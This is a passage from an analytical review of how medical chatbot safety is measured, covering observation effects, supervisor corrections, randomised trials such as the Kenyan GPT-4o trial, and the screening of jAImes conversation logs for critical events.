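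*Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* comes closer to measuring disclosure. People admitted to more socially undesirable behaviour when the interviewer was automated, and more in text than by voice. The automated interviewer clearly changed answers about how often people drank alcohol, the kind of information a chatbot needs before it comments on a medicine. But the study compared human and automated interviewers, so it doesn't show how much of the increase in disclosure would remain if a human read the automated interview as it happened.

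Lee (2021), in *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*, studied the effect of introducing a human reader later. For three weeks, 47 university students in Japan chatted daily with a chatbot, which sometimes asked sensitive questions. It then introduced a psychiatrist and asked whether it could pass on their answers, which they could edit first. The students shared more than 90% of their answers, and the average depth of what they disclosed did not change. But they cut material from between 6% and 19% of answers, depending on which version of the chatbot they had used. One student had told the chatbot about sexual abuse by a former boyfriend and how frightened she had been. She sent the psychiatrist only the fact of the abuse, so a doctor would still learn the most important thing but not how she was coping. The students also knew from the start that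 the research team would read everything, so the experiment may understate how much people hold back when they go from having no human reader to having one.

Other studies found no difference. Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* describes an experiment in which people disclosed as much to a partner they believed was a person as to one they believed was a chatbot. In *Look into my eyes*, an avatar interviewed eyewitnesses, 39 of whom thought a hidden human controlled it and 14 of whom thought a computer did. The two groups reported similar amounts of correct information. But the groups were small, and they were not randomly assigned, because the witnesses formed these beliefs on their own.

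A physician's presence might even encourage some patients to say more. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 for a doctor in the room, 4.23 for a doctor on a screen and 3.85 for a chatbot. The difference between the chatbot and the on-screen doctor was not statistically significant, and the comparison was weak because most people in the on-screen group seem to have suspected their doctor was a machine. They averaged 5.12 out of 7 on a question about whether they had chatted with one. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of 15 participants felt freer because nobody seemed to be observing them, but some gave shallower answers because they didn't feel the obligation to engage that they would with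 a human listener.

The evidence suggests that patients are somewhat less likely to disclose things they are ashamed of when a physician is watching, but that being watched makes little difference to how they describe a sore throat. The Boston study excluded patients with mental health complaints, so the effect there was probably smaller than it would be in a study of sexual health or addiction.

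When patients withhold information, the chatbot is likely to look safer in the study than it would in ordinary use. If a heavy drinker hides his drinking and the chatbot suggests a painkiller that is risky for him, the advice looks reasonable to the supervisor. If a patient keeps suicidal thoughts to herself, nobody finds out how the chatbot would have responded.

### Doctors who know that researchers will read their notes

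The hand-washing studies are a better guide to clinicians than to patients, because they observed clinicians. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, became interested in the problem after their own trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination. Uptake rose in the practices that displayed the material and in those that did not, while public health data showed a fall. They wondered whether taking part in the trial had changed what happened in the practices. However, McCambridge and colleagues note that three controlled studies of health professionals found no effect.

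The Boston doctors knew that a questionnaire would follow each visit, so they might have asked an extra question, ordered an extra test or written a fuller note. Fuller notes help the researchers by making the reference diagnosis more reliable. But extra care during the visit makes safety harder to judge, because the doctor may catch a mistake by the AI that would have been missed at an ordinary visit. It also makes the doctors' treatment plans look better in comparison with AMIE's, which could count against the AI.

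### The supervisor as a filter

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in five of 500 conversations, a rate of 1%. Supervisors notice four of them and correct them with the patient during the debrief, but don't record these corrections as events. The researchers therefore report one dangerous reply in 500, or 0.2%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.95%, which is still below the true rate. A clinic that relied on the study and offered the chatbot to 10,000 patients without supervisors would expect 20 dangerous replies but get about 100.

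If supervisors correct each dangerous reply without recording it with a probability of 80%, the chance that all five are missing from the record is 0.8^5, or about a third. The researchers would then report no events and an upper bound of 0.6% on the event rate.

The arithmetic is the same as for reviewers who detect only 20% of events, but the patients are much better off. The 0.2% is a fair estimate of how often dangerous advice goes uncorrected when a supervisor is present, but it is misleading as an estimate for the chatbot alone. Supervisors are also likely to correct the most obvious dangers and miss subtler ones, so a developer who studies only the recorded events may spend months on the wrong faults.

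Following patients for longer does not solve this problem. One of the Boston supervisors explained to a patient when to seek emergency care. If that patient had later become worse and reached hospital in time, the chart would have shown a good outcome, but not whether AMIE's advice alone would have been enough. The doctor's appointment within five days could also have hidden the effect of AMIE's advice in this way.

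### Why old records escape only part of the problem

Reviews of old records mostly avoid the observation effect, because the visits were over before the study began. Patients in the Cedars-Sinai and Doctronic reviews expected to see a clinician after the chat, which may have changed what some of them wrote. But the products normally work this way, so the results should include any such effect.

Where a clinician followed the chatbot, the clinician could still catch its mistakes before they caused harm. How much this affects the result depends on whether the researchers count potential or actual harm. Zeltzer and colleagues could still see potential harm because they scored the AI's written advice, which stayed in the record whatever the physician did next. In the Kenyan study of GPT-4o, clinicians appear to have set aside 48 of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations, so the finding that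 none of this advice led to a bad outcome reflects the LLM and the clinicians together. When a doctor corrects a chatbot aloud and writes nothing down, a later reviewer may not learn that the patient needed correcting.

### Reducing the effects and what it costs

The easiest way to offset the filter is to report every correction as an event. The supervisor logs each remark, including those in the debrief, along with the AI's words that prompted it. A separate panel then judges what could have happened if the supervisor had said nothing. In the example above, this would bring the count back to five in 500. Where the supervisor interrupts a chat, the researchers can also save the reply that the AI was about to send. These steps take a few minutes per conversation and make the headline result look worse. Supervisors may also react to the rule by correcting trivial points or keeping quiet about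 doubtful ones.

Delayed review reduces the pressure on patients because nobody is reading their messages as they type. Gratch and colleagues describe an older survey method in which people write their answers on a sheet and seal it in an envelope. They answer more honestly than they do aloud, even though they know someone will eventually read the sheet. Reading transcripts an hour after the chat might have a similar benefit, but corrections then come late, as they do with Alan Health's chatbot Mo.

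A run-in period gives people time to get used to observation before the main measurements begin. It should work fairly well for doctors, who see many patients during a study. It is much less practical for patients, most of whom have a single chat about a single complaint. Researchers may exclude the run-in from their comparison of behaviour, but they should still report any harm that occurs during it.

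Secret monitoring is a poor alternative, even apart from the ethics, because staff can discover it. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* describes hospitals that used students to audit hand-washing. After about a month, the staff worked out who the students were.

Researchers can measure the observation effect directly by randomising how visible the monitoring is. Every patient agrees beforehand that a physician may be watching, and a physician does watch every chat. Half the patients meet the physician first and see a reminder on the screen, while the other half get no reminder and don't meet the physician until the debrief. Both groups have the same protection, and no patient is lied to, whereas some participants in the experiment by Gratch and colleagues were. The researchers can then compare how often patients in each group mention alcohol,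 disagree with the chatbot or paste in something from the internet.

This design will understate the full effect of being watched, because patients in the less visible group still know that someone may be there. It also needs a large sample. If 50% of patients mention alcohol under less visible monitoring and 40% under visible monitoring, the usual formula requires about 385 patients in each group, or 770 in all, nearly eight times as many as the Boston study had. A comparison of rare harms would need far more.

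Routine chat logs offer a cheaper way to check whether being watched changes patients' behaviour once a product is in ordinary use. Hospitals already make a similar check on hand hygiene. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* used Wi-Fi-enabled dispensers to measure how much staff changed their behaviour under observation, and ten observation periods within five weeks were enough for a statistically significant result. A chatbot also records every conversation automatically. If patients in the supervised study wrote longer messages and challenged the AI half as often as patients in routine use, the study's safety results probably won't carry over to routine use. But the two groups may also differ in age, illness and willingness to volunteer, and the developer may have changed the software since the study. The logs also contain private conversations, so researchers need permission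 to use them.

### What researchers owe the first patients

Close supervision protects a hundred patients in a study but could endanger millions later. If the supervisors hide the chatbot's faults, a regulator or hospital may approve it because its record makes it look safer than it is, and the later patients will have no physician to correct it. This is a serious concern, but it does not justify leaving the first patients unprotected.

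In the example of 500 conversations, removing the supervisors would expose four more patients to dangerous advice. The researchers would gain little, because they could have counted the same four replies by logging the supervisors' corrections. They couldn't learn from those logs how patients write when nobody is watching or whether patients act on bad advice. Those are good reasons to reduce observation eventually, but not while the rate of dangerous replies is still unknown. A supervisor who sees that a patient may be having a stroke has to speak up, even if this affects the data, and no consent form should remove that duty.

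Researchers can withdraw supervision gradually as evidence accumulates. They might move from live supervision to delayed review, starting with minor complaints, once several hundred logged conversations have needed few serious corrections. At each step, patients should know who will read their messages and how soon, because someone who wrongly believes that a doctor is watching may wait for the doctor to warn them.

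## Adding a randomly assigned comparison group

Researchers can log every correction and follow every patient and still not know how much harm the AI caused, because some patients get worse under any care. Suppose three of 100 patients who chat with an AI before a visit are in hospital two weeks later. The AI may have delayed their treatment, or they may have been ill enough to have gone to hospital anyway. The AI may even have kept a fourth patient out of hospital. Brodeur and colleagues had no comparison group, so reading more charts would not have helped them tell these possibilities apart.

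Improvement is just as hard to interpret without a comparison group. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) randomly assigned adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list. A summary on the National Elf Service's mental health research blog, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, reports that after four weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list. Without the waiting list, readers would have credited Therabot with the whole 6.13-point improvement, although more than 40% of it would probably have happened anyway.

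To put the comparison formally, let p₁ be the share of patients who would come to harm if all of them used the AI, and p₀ the share who would come to harm if none of them did. The effect of the AI on harm is the difference:

p₁ − p₀

A study with one group estimates only p₁. If p₁ is 3%, the AI causes ten extra harms per 1,000 patients when p₀ is 2%, but prevents ten when p₀ is 4%. Researchers can't observe p₀ in the patients who used the AI, so they have to estimate it from other patients. If they randomly assign patients to use the AI or not, the two groups would have the same expected rate of harm without it, so the difference between their observed rates is an unbiased estimate of p₁ − p₀.

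Random assignment balances the groups only on average and only at the start. If ten of 100 patients have heart disease, for example, chance will put seven or more of them in one group nearly a third of the time. Larger groups reduce this problem, but they do not help if more patients later drop out of one group or if researchers look harder for harm in one group. A trial might also find ten extra hospital admissions per 1,000 patients in the AI group, but researchers could not tell which patients the AI had harmed.

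### Whom to randomise, and against what

Randomly assigning individual patients gives the most information for a given number of people, and it suits a chatbot that patients use before they see a clinician. But the same doctor then treats patients in both groups. A doctor who has read the AI's questions may ask control patients the same questions, which makes the groups more alike.

Assigning clinicians reduces this problem, and it is often the only practical choice when the AI advises the clinician, who can't forget its advice between patients. Assigning whole clinics also keeps colleagues from passing on what they learned. But it requires more patients, and with only 16 clinics, one clinic in an unusually sick neighbourhood could skew the result. With the two-stage design of *Directional AI Advice*, researchers can also measure the spillover by comparing two groups of patients without access,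 those whose doctor had other patients with access and those whose doctor had none.

The choice of control group determines what p₀ means. A clinic that wants to add a chatbot before its visits should compare it with its usual care. An insurer that wants to replace its nurses' advice line should compare the chatbot with the nurses, since a chatbot could be safer than no advice but more dangerous than a nurse. A group that gets no advice is the right comparison only for people who would otherwise get none.

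*Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the plan for a review of chatbot trials, warns that researchers often compare an engaging chatbot with something minimal, such as a little educational material, which can bias the estimated effect. Some large trials have no group without AI. In Google Research's *SymptomAI*, for example, 13,917 people each talked to one of five AI agents.

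### Better, or no worse by a stated margin

In a superiority trial, researchers test whether one group did better than the other. For safety, they usually want to show that the AI is not much worse, which requires a non-inferiority trial. They set a margin in advance, the largest amount of extra harm they would accept, and conclude that the AI is not much worse only if the whole confidence interval for p₁ − p₀ lies below it. With a margin of 0.5 percentage points, an interval from −0.4 to +0.3 passes and one from −0.4 to +0.7 fails, although neither shows a significant difference.

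A smaller margin requires many more patients. If 1% of patients come to harm in both groups, the usual calculation gives about 1,550 patients per group for a margin of one percentage point and about 6,200 for half a point. Even the half-point margin would allow 5,000 extra harmed patients per million users. Researchers should therefore set the margin according to the severity of the harm, with a wider margin for return visits than for strokes.

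Careless errors, such as missing events or letting patients end up in the wrong group, usually make a real difference between the groups look smaller. This makes a product that works less likely to pass a superiority trial, but it makes a dangerous product more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial, so a developer running the second kind has less reason to fix the errors.

A claim of non-inferiority also depends on what the researchers measured. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that AMIE was non-inferior to 21 primary care physicians in management reasoning. The trial used 100 simulated cases, and specialists judged the quality of the reasoning, so it did not measure injuries to patients.

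### Blinding the judges and counting harms equally

Patients nearly always know whether they talked to a chatbot, and this can affect how they rate their care or report symptoms. Researchers can hide the assignment when they compare two chatbots. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a trial of two versions of the therapy app Woebot, one using generative AI. In the generative group, 66% correctly identified their version, compared with 34% in the other group. If participants could only choose between the two versions, about two-thirds of each group guessed they had the generative one, so their guesses didn't depend on which version they had and the blinding worked.

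Even when the control group gets no chatbot, the panel that judges outcomes can be blinded to which group each patient was in. Someone outside the panel first has to remove every mention of the AI from the records, including patients' remarks such as "the chatbot told me to wait".

Trials can easily fail to count harms the same way in both groups. In *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 100 hospital patients in China to a chatbot or to ordinary teaching by nurses. Two staff members checked the chatbot's records every day for possible risks, but nobody systematically monitored the control group. Two patients died, both in the control group, and the researchers left them out of the analysis along with the drop-outs, although a safety analysis has to include every death.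 The deaths are not evidence that the chatbot protects people, since chance alone would put both in the control group about a quarter of the time.

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a better approach, a trial of a therapy app with a control group. The researchers asked all participants to report any adverse health event, whether or not it seemed related to the app. About 37% of the 322 people in the AI group reported one, which might have looked alarming without a control group, but so did 38% of the 209 controls. No event was serious.

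A comparison group can also reveal a harm that researchers might otherwise attribute to the patients' illness. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a systematic review, describes a trial of an online treatment for people distressed about their appearance. In the treatment group, 32% had mild adverse events such as increased anxiety, compared with 13% of those who received supportive therapy. Most of these events passed within three months.

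### The Kenyan trial

Probably the most informative trial so far on what happens to patients afterwards tested an AI that advised clinicians and did not talk to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda Health clinics in Kenya to use the clinics' record system with or without advice from GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya. GPT-4o read the notes as the officers entered them and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with its suggestions.

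The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients in both groups on days 3 and 14 without knowing each patient's group. Two physicians then separately judged each reported event from summaries that also omitted the patient's group.

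Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). On these counts, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the AI. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

Raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions when the groups contain different mixes of patients. In this invented example, the AI group does better at both clinics but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often:

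| | Control: treatment failures | AI: treatment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

Something similar probably happened in Kenya. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the controls, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The researchers randomised the officers in blocks, apparently without balancing them within each clinic. Their estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these results are not independent because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. A few busy officers with many failures could also have distorted the raw totals.

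The adjusted figure deserves more weight because it comes closer to comparing patients at the same clinic. Still, it is a concern when the direction of a result depends on a statistical model. Researchers can mostly avoid this by randomising separately within each clinic.

Agweyu and colleagues translate the interval into a range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which is fairly reassuring about treatment failure in general. The interval is much less informative about serious harm, because return visits with unresolved symptoms count the same as deaths, so a fall in return visits could hide a rise in deaths. Hospital admission or death occurred in 14 patients in the AI group and 17 controls, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The AI might have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. The upper end would mean about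 three extra admissions or deaths per 1,000 patients.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, and they set no safety margin in advance. In the abstract they call the AI's assistance safe, but in the discussion they caution that the lack of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence". The caution is the better reading. The results would have met a margin of two extra failures per 1,000, but a margin chosen after the results are known can be picked to fit them.

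Reviewers also read 1,000 of the LLM's outputs that had triggered a red signal and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial still detected no increase in actual harm. The officers could ignore the advice, and they did not follow it at all in 23% of these cases.

### Trials in which patients talked to the AI

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, one group of patients used PreA alone on their phones, a second used it with a staff member's help, and a third did not use it. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, and the specialist received a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The analysis covered 2,069 patients. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after patients had used PreA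 alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it, and patients and specialists rated the experience more highly.

The main outcomes were consultation time, ease of communication and the specialists' view of how well the report helped to coordinate care. The paper reports no comparison of harm. This is a serious gap because a specialist might miss something in a shorter consultation, and finding out would have required following the patients afterwards. The researchers compared a sample of clinical notes and found no systematic difference between the groups, but many notes left out the diagnosis or the tests, so they are weak evidence about mistakes.

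Alan, the French health insurer behind Mo, already ran a service for members to chat with a doctor. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) used this service to compare Mo, whose messages physicians reviewed, with physicians alone. Over three weeks, the researchers offered Mo at random in 474 of 926 eligible conversations. The trial mainly aimed to compare patients' experience. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Mo, at 4.58 out of 5 against 4.42, but only 20% of patients answered the survey, and patients in the control group answered more often.

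The supervising physicians rated safety in the 298 conversations that patients completed with Mo. They considered none dangerous overall, but flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. They also hid three of Mo's 1,265 messages from patients, and the researchers report that no harm resulted. Nobody rated the physicians' conversations in the same way, so the trial does not compare safety between its randomised groups. This seems like a missed opportunity, because Alan had the transcripts of both groups and a blinded panel could have rated a sample from each.

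In the Therabot trial, 106 people used the chatbot and 104 were on a waiting list. The trial mainly measured symptoms, which improved enough to matter to patients. The National Elf Service reports that staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The corrections show that the chatbot made mistakes. The safety concerns are harder to interpret, because people on the waiting list may have been in danger just as often but sent no messages for staff to read. Comparing the two groups' safety fairly would have required asking both about suicidal thoughts and emergency care on the same days. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found that other trials of therapy chatbots also reported adverse events inconsistently, and often not at all.

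The last column of the table shows the smallest increase in harm that each trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting if 1% of the control group had come to harm and the researchers had counted every case. The figures are approximate and come from the usual formula for comparing two groups. The Kenyan figure also allows for the fact that patients seen by the same officer tend to be similar.

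| Trial | Control group | Was harm a main outcome? | Detectable rise from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (Agweyu and colleagues) | Clinical officers without AI | Partly, within treatment failure | To 1.8% |
| PreA (Tao and colleagues) | Specialist visit without the chatbot | No | To just over 3% |
| Mo (Lizée and colleagues) | Chat with a physician | No; rated only in Mo's conversations | To 3.8% |
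| Therabot (Heinz and colleagues) | Waiting list | No; staff interventions counted with Therabot only | To about 9% |

None of the three trials in which patients talked to the AI was large enough to detect a doubling of a harm that affects one patient in 100. Lizée and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be too small to reveal rare but important safety problems.

A trial by Google and Included Health, an American virtual care provider, may eventually do better. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, subject to ethics approval. They plan to recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare conversational AI with standard clinical practice. Google has since said that the study is under way, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. The February announcement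 gives neither the number of patients nor the outcomes to be measured, so it is too early to tell whether the trial will be able to detect serious harm.

### Drop-outs and control patients who use other chatbots

People who stop using a chatbot may do so because it gave them bad advice or because they became too ill to type. Of the 474 patients whom Alan offered Mo, 53 did not respond in time, 81 declined and 42 left before the end, so the safety ratings cover 63% of the patients randomly assigned to receive the offer. To preserve the benefit of random assignment, researchers have to compare everyone they offered the AI with everyone they did not, including people who never used it. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It estimates the effect of offering the AI, which is weaker than the effect of using it, so researchers should also report harms among users.

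Intention-to-treat analysis does not help when the outcome is missing. In Kenya, the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 controls. If treatment failed for 10% of the missing patients in each group, the number of failures would rise only from 102 to about 108 in the AI group and from 94 to about 97 in the control group. But if it failed for all 61 and none of the 29, the failure rate would be 3.4% in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. That extreme is very unlikely, but 90 missing patients can matter when there are fewer than 200 known treatment failures. Researchers should check hospital and death records for the people they can't reach, since some may be too ill to answer the phone or may have died.

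Control patients may also use a public chatbot, which could make a harmful AI look harmless because many of the controls are taking the same risk. In the Woebot trial, 80% of participants in both groups already used some kind of AI when they joined. If 30% of control patients ask a public chatbot about their symptoms, and that chatbot is as risky as the one in the trial, the observed difference shrinks to 70% of p₁ − p₀ and researchers need about twice as many patients to detect it.

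Forbidding control patients to use chatbots would be hard to enforce and would make their care less typical. Excluding those who use one would be worse, because they probably differ from the rest in age, worry or access to a doctor. It is better to ask both groups what they consulted and keep everyone in the analysis. The trial then measures the effect of adding a clinic's own chatbot when patients already have access to others. Most clinics need to know this effect, but it does not show how dangerous chatbots are compared with no chatbot.

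### The cost in time

Randomising patients can be quick. Alan collected 926 eligible conversations in three weeks because its chat service already existed. At that pace, it would have taken about 15 weeks to reach the 4,600 patients needed to detect a rise in harm from 1% to 2%. Following up those patients would have taken more work. The Kenyan researchers had to screen 17,626 people and plan two telephone calls for each of the thousands they enrolled.

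Even an efficient trial must run for a very long time to compare rare events. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in the rates of such events, and they decided not to extend the trial. Enrolling 100,000 patients at their existing rate would have taken nearly two and a half years. Publication adds further delay. Their paper appeared 11 months after the last patient enrolled, and a developer may change an AI model several times in that time.

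A sensible compromise is to randomise enough patients to measure fairly common harms, such as unplanned emergency visits, and have blinded reviewers rate potential harm in both groups. If the clinic then adopts the chatbot, it can introduce the tool at its sites in random order. The sites still waiting serve as controls, and researchers can keep counting hospital admissions and deaths from routine records for longer than the budget of a separate trial would allow.

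## Checking conversations that no clinician supervised

Hospital records can show that a patient died or was admitted, but what a chatbot told the patient beforehand is usually recorded only in the chat logs. When a company or charity opens a chatbot to the public, no clinician reads along, no appointment has to follow and there is seldom a control group, so the logs may be researchers' only evidence about safety. They are valuable because users are asking about their own illness with no physician on the call, which should greatly reduce the observation effect.

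### Screening every conversation and sampling the rest

Clinicians can't read every conversation a popular chatbot has, and reading most of them would waste their time. Researchers can instead record all the conversations and have a program, usually another LLM, flag those that look dangerous. Clinicians read the flagged conversations and decide which contain a real problem. They also read a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many problems the program missed.

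Suppose clinicians find a dangerous conversations among those the program flagged. The program passed another G, and clinicians find b dangerous ones in a random sample of n of these. The estimated total is:

a + G × b/n

Suppose a program flags 500 of 10,000 conversations, and clinicians find 20 dangerous ones among them. The clinicians then read a random sample of 200 from the other 9,500 and find two more. Each sampled conversation represents 47.5 conversations, so the estimated total is 20 + 95, or 115, compared with the 20 that researchers would have reported without the sample. The program caught about 17% of the estimated total.

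### Nine critical events in jAImes

Lange and colleagues used this method on jAImes, the German chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease. They call the method CARE-LLM, short for Conversation-level AI Real-world Evaluation. In its final step, the operator sorts the confirmed failures by cause and fixes them accordingly, for example by adding documents or rewriting the emergency instructions.

The study covered all 2,035 conversations from 11 November 2025 to 20 March 2026. Most were short, and 42% consisted of a single message. Mistral Medium, an LLM that was not part of jAImes, rated 1,803 conversations as good, 224 as partially adequate and eight as inadequate. It flagged 212 for human review. Users had given negative or mixed feedback on 28 conversations, 16 of which the LLM had flagged. The other 12 were added to the 212, so 224 conversations were sent to a clinician.

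| Conversations | Number | Who checked them | Critical events confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,035 | An LLM | – |
| Flagged by the LLM or by user feedback | 224 | Lange | – |
| Passed on by Lange for detailed review | 45 | Two neurologists | 5 |
| Random sample of those rated good | 100 | The same two neurologists, 50 each | 4 |

Three of the five critical events among the flagged conversations involved users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. In two of these, jAImes gave emergency contacts, but the neurologists judged that its response fell short of the intended protocol. In the third, the user had recently been diagnosed with Parkinson's. The message did not trigger the emergency response, and jAImes offered no crisis contacts or other direct support. In one of the other two events, jAImes gave false information about a clinical trial. In the other, a safety filter cut off an exchange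 that looked like an attempt to get around the chatbot's rules.

All four events in the random sample were errors about medicines. jAImes inappropriately recommended memantine for dementia in Parkinson's disease. It also recommended amantadine for tremor, which is not a first-line treatment for it. It misstated how long a prolonged-release form of levodopa lasts, and it misidentified a levodopa preparation as selegiline, a different drug.

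Four in 100 is 4%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Applying the paper's figures to the 1,803 conversations rated good gives an estimate of about 72 critical events, with a range of roughly 29 to 177. Flagging found five. Lange and colleagues give no overall rate, and they warn against adding the five and the four to get one. The LLM rated and flagged conversations separately, so a flagged conversation could also have had a good rating, and a sum might count some events twice. Flagging found about one in 15 of the critical events at the central estimate, and fewer than one in five even if the true number is near the bottom of the range.

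A larger sample would have made the range much narrower. If clinicians had read 400 of the good conversations and found the same 4%, it would have been about 45 to 115. Reading another 300 conversations, many only a message or two long, seems a reasonable amount of work for a service that people with a serious illness rely on.

The method also left at least eight of the conversations that the LLM rated less than good without human review, and these could not appear in the random sample either. The LLM gave that rating to 232 conversations, but only 224 conversations of any rating went to Lange.

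All critical events count equally in these numbers, although some were clearly more dangerous than others. Failing to respond to a suicidal message could lead to a death, and a patient who confuses levodopa with selegiline might take the wrong tablets. The false information jAImes gave about a trial included the wrong workplace for its lead investigator, an error that seems unlikely to harm anyone. A severity scale would have shown whether the 72 estimated events were mostly dangerous or mostly minor.

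### Why the automatic check missed them

The LLM seems to have been better at recognising emergencies than factual errors. A message about suicide contains words that any reader would notice, but a wrong statement about a drug can appear in a calm, well-written answer, and detecting it requires knowledge of pharmacology. Mistral Medium may have been a poor choice for this task because Mistral Small, a smaller model from the same company, drafted jAImes's answers from its documents, and the two models may have learned some of the same mistakes.

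The developer of jAImes also wrote the instructions that the LLM used to rate the conversations. A developer is likely to look for the failures he has already thought of, though nothing suggests that this one made the instructions lenient on purpose. An outside clinician could have written the instructions instead. It would also help to ask the LLM a separate question about each kind of failure, such as whether every statement about a drug agrees with a standard reference, because a good tone can offset a wrong fact in a single overall rating.

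The random sample contained no suicidal messages, but this is only slightly reassuring. By the rule of three, finding none in 100 conversations is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, or about 54 of the 1,803 conversations. The true number is probably much lower, but a random sample of this size is a poor way to look for something so rare. It would be more useful to search all the logs for words about death, self-harm and despair, and have a clinician read every match.

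Drug errors are easier to target. About 46% of all conversations concerned medicines. If the share was similar among the good conversations, and all the missed errors were in conversations about medicines, a sample of 100 good conversations about medicines would contain about nine critical events instead of four. Lange and colleagues chose a simple random sample because they did not yet know which topics were riskiest. In a second round they could sample conversations about medicines more heavily, provided they weight the results and keep reading some of the other conversations, where new kinds of failure might appear.

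The neurologists may have missed errors too. Each read half of the sample alone, and they discussed only conversations that one of them had marked as possibly critical. They recorded five as critical and confirmed four. Discussion could remove false alarms but not recover errors that a reader had missed, so the true rate may be higher than 4%. Having both neurologists read even 30 of the same conversations would have given some idea of how often they missed errors.

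### Late screening and anonymous users

The automatic check ran only after the 129-day study period ended, so some messages were four months old before anyone looked at them. In the meantime, any fault in the emergency response could affect other users. The operator revised the emergency protocol within two days of the end of the study. When the researchers retested the conversation in which the protocol had failed, the new version responded as intended.

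Daily screening would have been practical, because jAImes had about 16 conversations a day and the LLM would have flagged fewer than two of them. A clinician could have read these quickly and might have found the fault in the emergency response months earlier. Daily screening is too slow for suicidal messages, but a separate program could check each message as it arrives and display a crisis line itself, without relying on the chatbot to follow its instructions.

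Even immediate review would not have let a clinician telephone the user, because jAImes users are anonymous. The researchers reconsidered this after finding the missed emergency but kept the service anonymous, since people may be more willing to disclose stigmatised problems that way. This is a reasonable choice, but nobody knows whether the suicidal user found help or whether anyone took memantine on the chatbot's advice. The study measured only potential harm. The researchers also could not tell whether ten conversations came from ten people or from one, so the published intervals may understate the real uncertainty.

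At the end of a chat, an operator could ask users whether they would answer a short questionnaire two weeks later. People who agreed would differ from those who refused, and anyone who had become very ill might not reply. Still, a few hundred answers to "What did you do next?" would provide information that transcripts can't.

The developer of jAImes shares first authorship of the study, and the president of the foundation that operates jAImes is another author. To limit the conflict of interest, the researchers left the final decisions about critical events to two neurologists with no commercial, financial or governance ties to the developer's firm or the foundation. This is better protection than most developer-led studies have. But the paper lists only two affiliations, the developer's firm and the neurology department at Würzburg University Hospital, so the neurologists apparently work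 in the same department as the foundation's president. Lange also set aside 179 of the 224 flagged conversations before the neurologists saw any of them. A second reader could have checked a sample of those 179.

The researchers concede that jAImes opened to the public without a formal safety study. Clinicians had tested it informally for about six months without finding any of these failures. Screening the logs afterwards was a good way to find them, but users had already been exposed to them. Asking an earlier version a few hundred questions about Parkinson's drugs might have revealed the same kind of error without putting anyone at risk.

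### What complaints and lawsuits can add

Some failures come to light only because a patient, relative or doctor reports them. These reports require almost no work from researchers and can reveal an injury that a chat log would never show. But patients can report bad advice only if they realise it was bad. In the jAImes study, every conversation with negative feedback went to Lange for review, so apparently none of the four users who received wrong information about medicines in the sampled conversations had complained. Lange and colleagues also argue that voluntary reporting gives too little information about harm from AI, citing an analysis by Handley and colleagues of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

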